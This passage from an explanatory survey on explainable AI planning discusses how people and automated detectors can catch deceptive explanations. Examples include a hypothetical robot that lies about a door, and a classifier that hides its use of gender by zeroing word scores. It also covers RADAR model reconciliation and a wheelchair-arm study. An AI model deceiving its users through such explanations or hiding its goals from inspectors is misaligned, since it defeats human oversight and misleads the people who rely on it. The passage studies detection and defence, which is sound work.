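People can also catch a false explanation by comparing what the robot has told them. *Truthful AI* warns that a conversational system could lie to the people who know least and tell the truth to those who might catch a lie. Suppose the robot tells someone who used the door yesterday about heaps x and y, but tells someone with only a blueprint that there is no door. These two people could discover the lie by talking to each other. They should look for contradictions rather than mere differences, because an honest planner also gives different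 explanations to people who start with different beliefs.

Someone who suspects there is a better plan can ask for it. RADAR-X, which Valmeekam and colleagues built for people planning a response to a fire, lets users list the actions they want in the plan and their order. If such a plan is possible in the system's model, RADAR-X offers one, even if it is less efficient than the original. If not, RADAR-X looks for the smallest set of facts that rules out every plan of that kind, and suggests alternatives that keep as much of the request as possible.

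If the robot handled requests this way, the person could expose the lie by asking for a route through the door and getting one. But they have to think of the alternative first, and someone who believes the wall is standing won't ask for a route through the gap.

An agent's claim that there is no such plan can also be hard to verify. In hybrid systems, a planner may fail to find a plan that exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* therefore uses a separate method to try to prove that no plan exists, by analyzing which states the system can reach within set limits.

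### Refusing an update

RADAR, the system on which RADAR-X is based, lets the user reject its explanations. Sengupta, Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) designed it for experts who know most of the relevant facts but may still need help with a plan. In the firefighting example in Sreedharan and colleagues' book, the commander accepts the rule about alerting the fire chief when it applies to rescuers but rejects it for big engines. RADAR changes its own model to match and makes a new plan. When the commander asks for an explanation of that plan, RADAR has nothing to report, because no remaining difference between its model and the commander's affects the plan.

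The commander can accept or reject each fact separately, so a mistake in one doesn't force them to reject the whole explanation. But if the commander and RADAR end up agreeing, that doesn't prove either is right. If big engines do require an alert, the commander has put an error into RADAR's model, and a validator using that model would approve the new plan.

A person can also expose a false reason by rejecting it. Suppose the person knows that the door exists and rejects the robot's claim that it doesn't. The robot already knew about the door, so the correction gives it no reason to change its route. The person will then see it stick to route C even though they have rejected the only reason it gave, and can ask for another.

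An honest robot might stick to its route too, so doing so doesn't prove that the robot lied. If it has reported {x, y} and the person says heap y is gone, C is still the best route because heap z is also on B. If they say heap x is gone, the robot should switch to A.

People can refuse a false update only if they know enough to recognize it as false. A fire commander may well know when to alert a fire chief, but someone outside a damaged building may not know what is in the doorway. Valmeekam and colleagues cite *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that such systems help people make faster and better decisions, but people could make better decisions overall and still accept false rules.

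### Correcting each other

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* describes a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm that its user can correct in ordinary language. If the robot says it can't carry out a task because the microwave is closed, the user can reply that it is open. The system then updates the robot's model and recalculates which actions are possible.

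If the user says that the robot has missed an object, a model that can interpret images searches the camera view for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair to see better. If the object still isn't found, the system adds it to the robot's model anyway. Letting the user override what the robot has seen helps when the robot is wrong, but it provides little protection against the user's mistakes.

The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. The replies were correct in every case where the robot hadn't located an object and in 79% of cases where a condition for an action wasn't met. Suggestions for finding a missing object were correct 78% of the time.

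Some mistakes came from the names in the robot's model, which listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name. The language model sometimes mistook the cabinet for a bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of unusual names, accuracy for unmet conditions rose from 79% to 92%. The test covered only 11 situations, or 33 replies, so the improvement amounts to four or five replies.

These tests are relevant to honest errors because a user can correct the robot's belief only if the explanation reports that belief accurately. Before the researchers added the dictionary, about a fifth of the explanations of unmet conditions didn't. The tests involved no deliberate deception, and the researchers haven't yet run a study with users, so the results don't show whether people would notice a false explanation or how often they would "correct" a true one.

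### Detecting deception automatically

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) was an early attempt to detect deceptive explanations automatically. It covers programs that sort texts into categories and explain each decision by scoring how much every word contributed to it. A deceptive program might hide its use of gender by setting the scores of all gendered words to zero. In an experiment with 200 participants, the researchers found that altered explanations could fool people.

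They also proved that some deception is undetectable from a system's output. If a program always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and its explanations match, someone who doesn't know what a cat is can't catch it. Similarly, if a robot never used a building's door and always denied that the door existed, its words and routes would be consistent with a building that had no door.

Hidden factors are sometimes easier to find. Suppose two job applications differ only in one word, which the program ignores according to its explanation. If the program accepts one application and rejects the other, the word must have affected the decision. Schneider and colleagues point out that the available data may not contain such a pair, but an inspector is more likely to find one in a larger collection.

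An inspector who can run the planner can create these pairs. To test whether the robot wants only a photograph, they could simulate the same building with an uncomfortable pool area and see whether the robot's route changes. If it does, comfort matters to the robot, whatever goal it has disclosed. If it doesn't, the robot may still have a hidden goal that this change didn't affect.

Taraz and colleagues made a similar comparison when they ran their office agents with and without Alice's wish to avoid Bob. The comparison revealed a motive that couldn't be inferred from her calendar.

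For cases without such pairs, Schneider and colleagues tried two kinds of automatic detector. The first learns from explanations that people have already labeled as honest or deceptive. It identified even seemingly minor deception with over 80% accuracy, provided it had enough knowledge of the subject. The second needs no labels and instead trains several substitute programs to imitate the suspect program's decisions. It generates honest explanations for the substitutes, then checks whether the suspect program's explanations differ from these by more than these differ from one another. Because the substitutes are only approximations, an unusual explanation is a reason to investigate rather than proof of deception.

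An observer could apply the same idea to a planner by inferring its model from many of its routes. If the robot denies that the door exists but drives through it the next day, its behavior contradicts its explanation. A single route would rarely be enough, since many models can make the same route look best.

More recently, researchers have used language models to check explanations, as in the lunar rover study. This resembles the test against M^R, but is done in ordinary language. It can catch a claim that the data don't support, but a true statement that leaves out the collapsed wall would pass.

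The checkers also make mistakes, and one of the two in the rover study proved unreliable. In the wheelchair study, the language model's ratings closely matched one author's, but the same model had produced the explanations. A model that checks its own explanations may miss its own errors, so close agreement with one person on 40 situations isn't enough to justify using it as the only checker.
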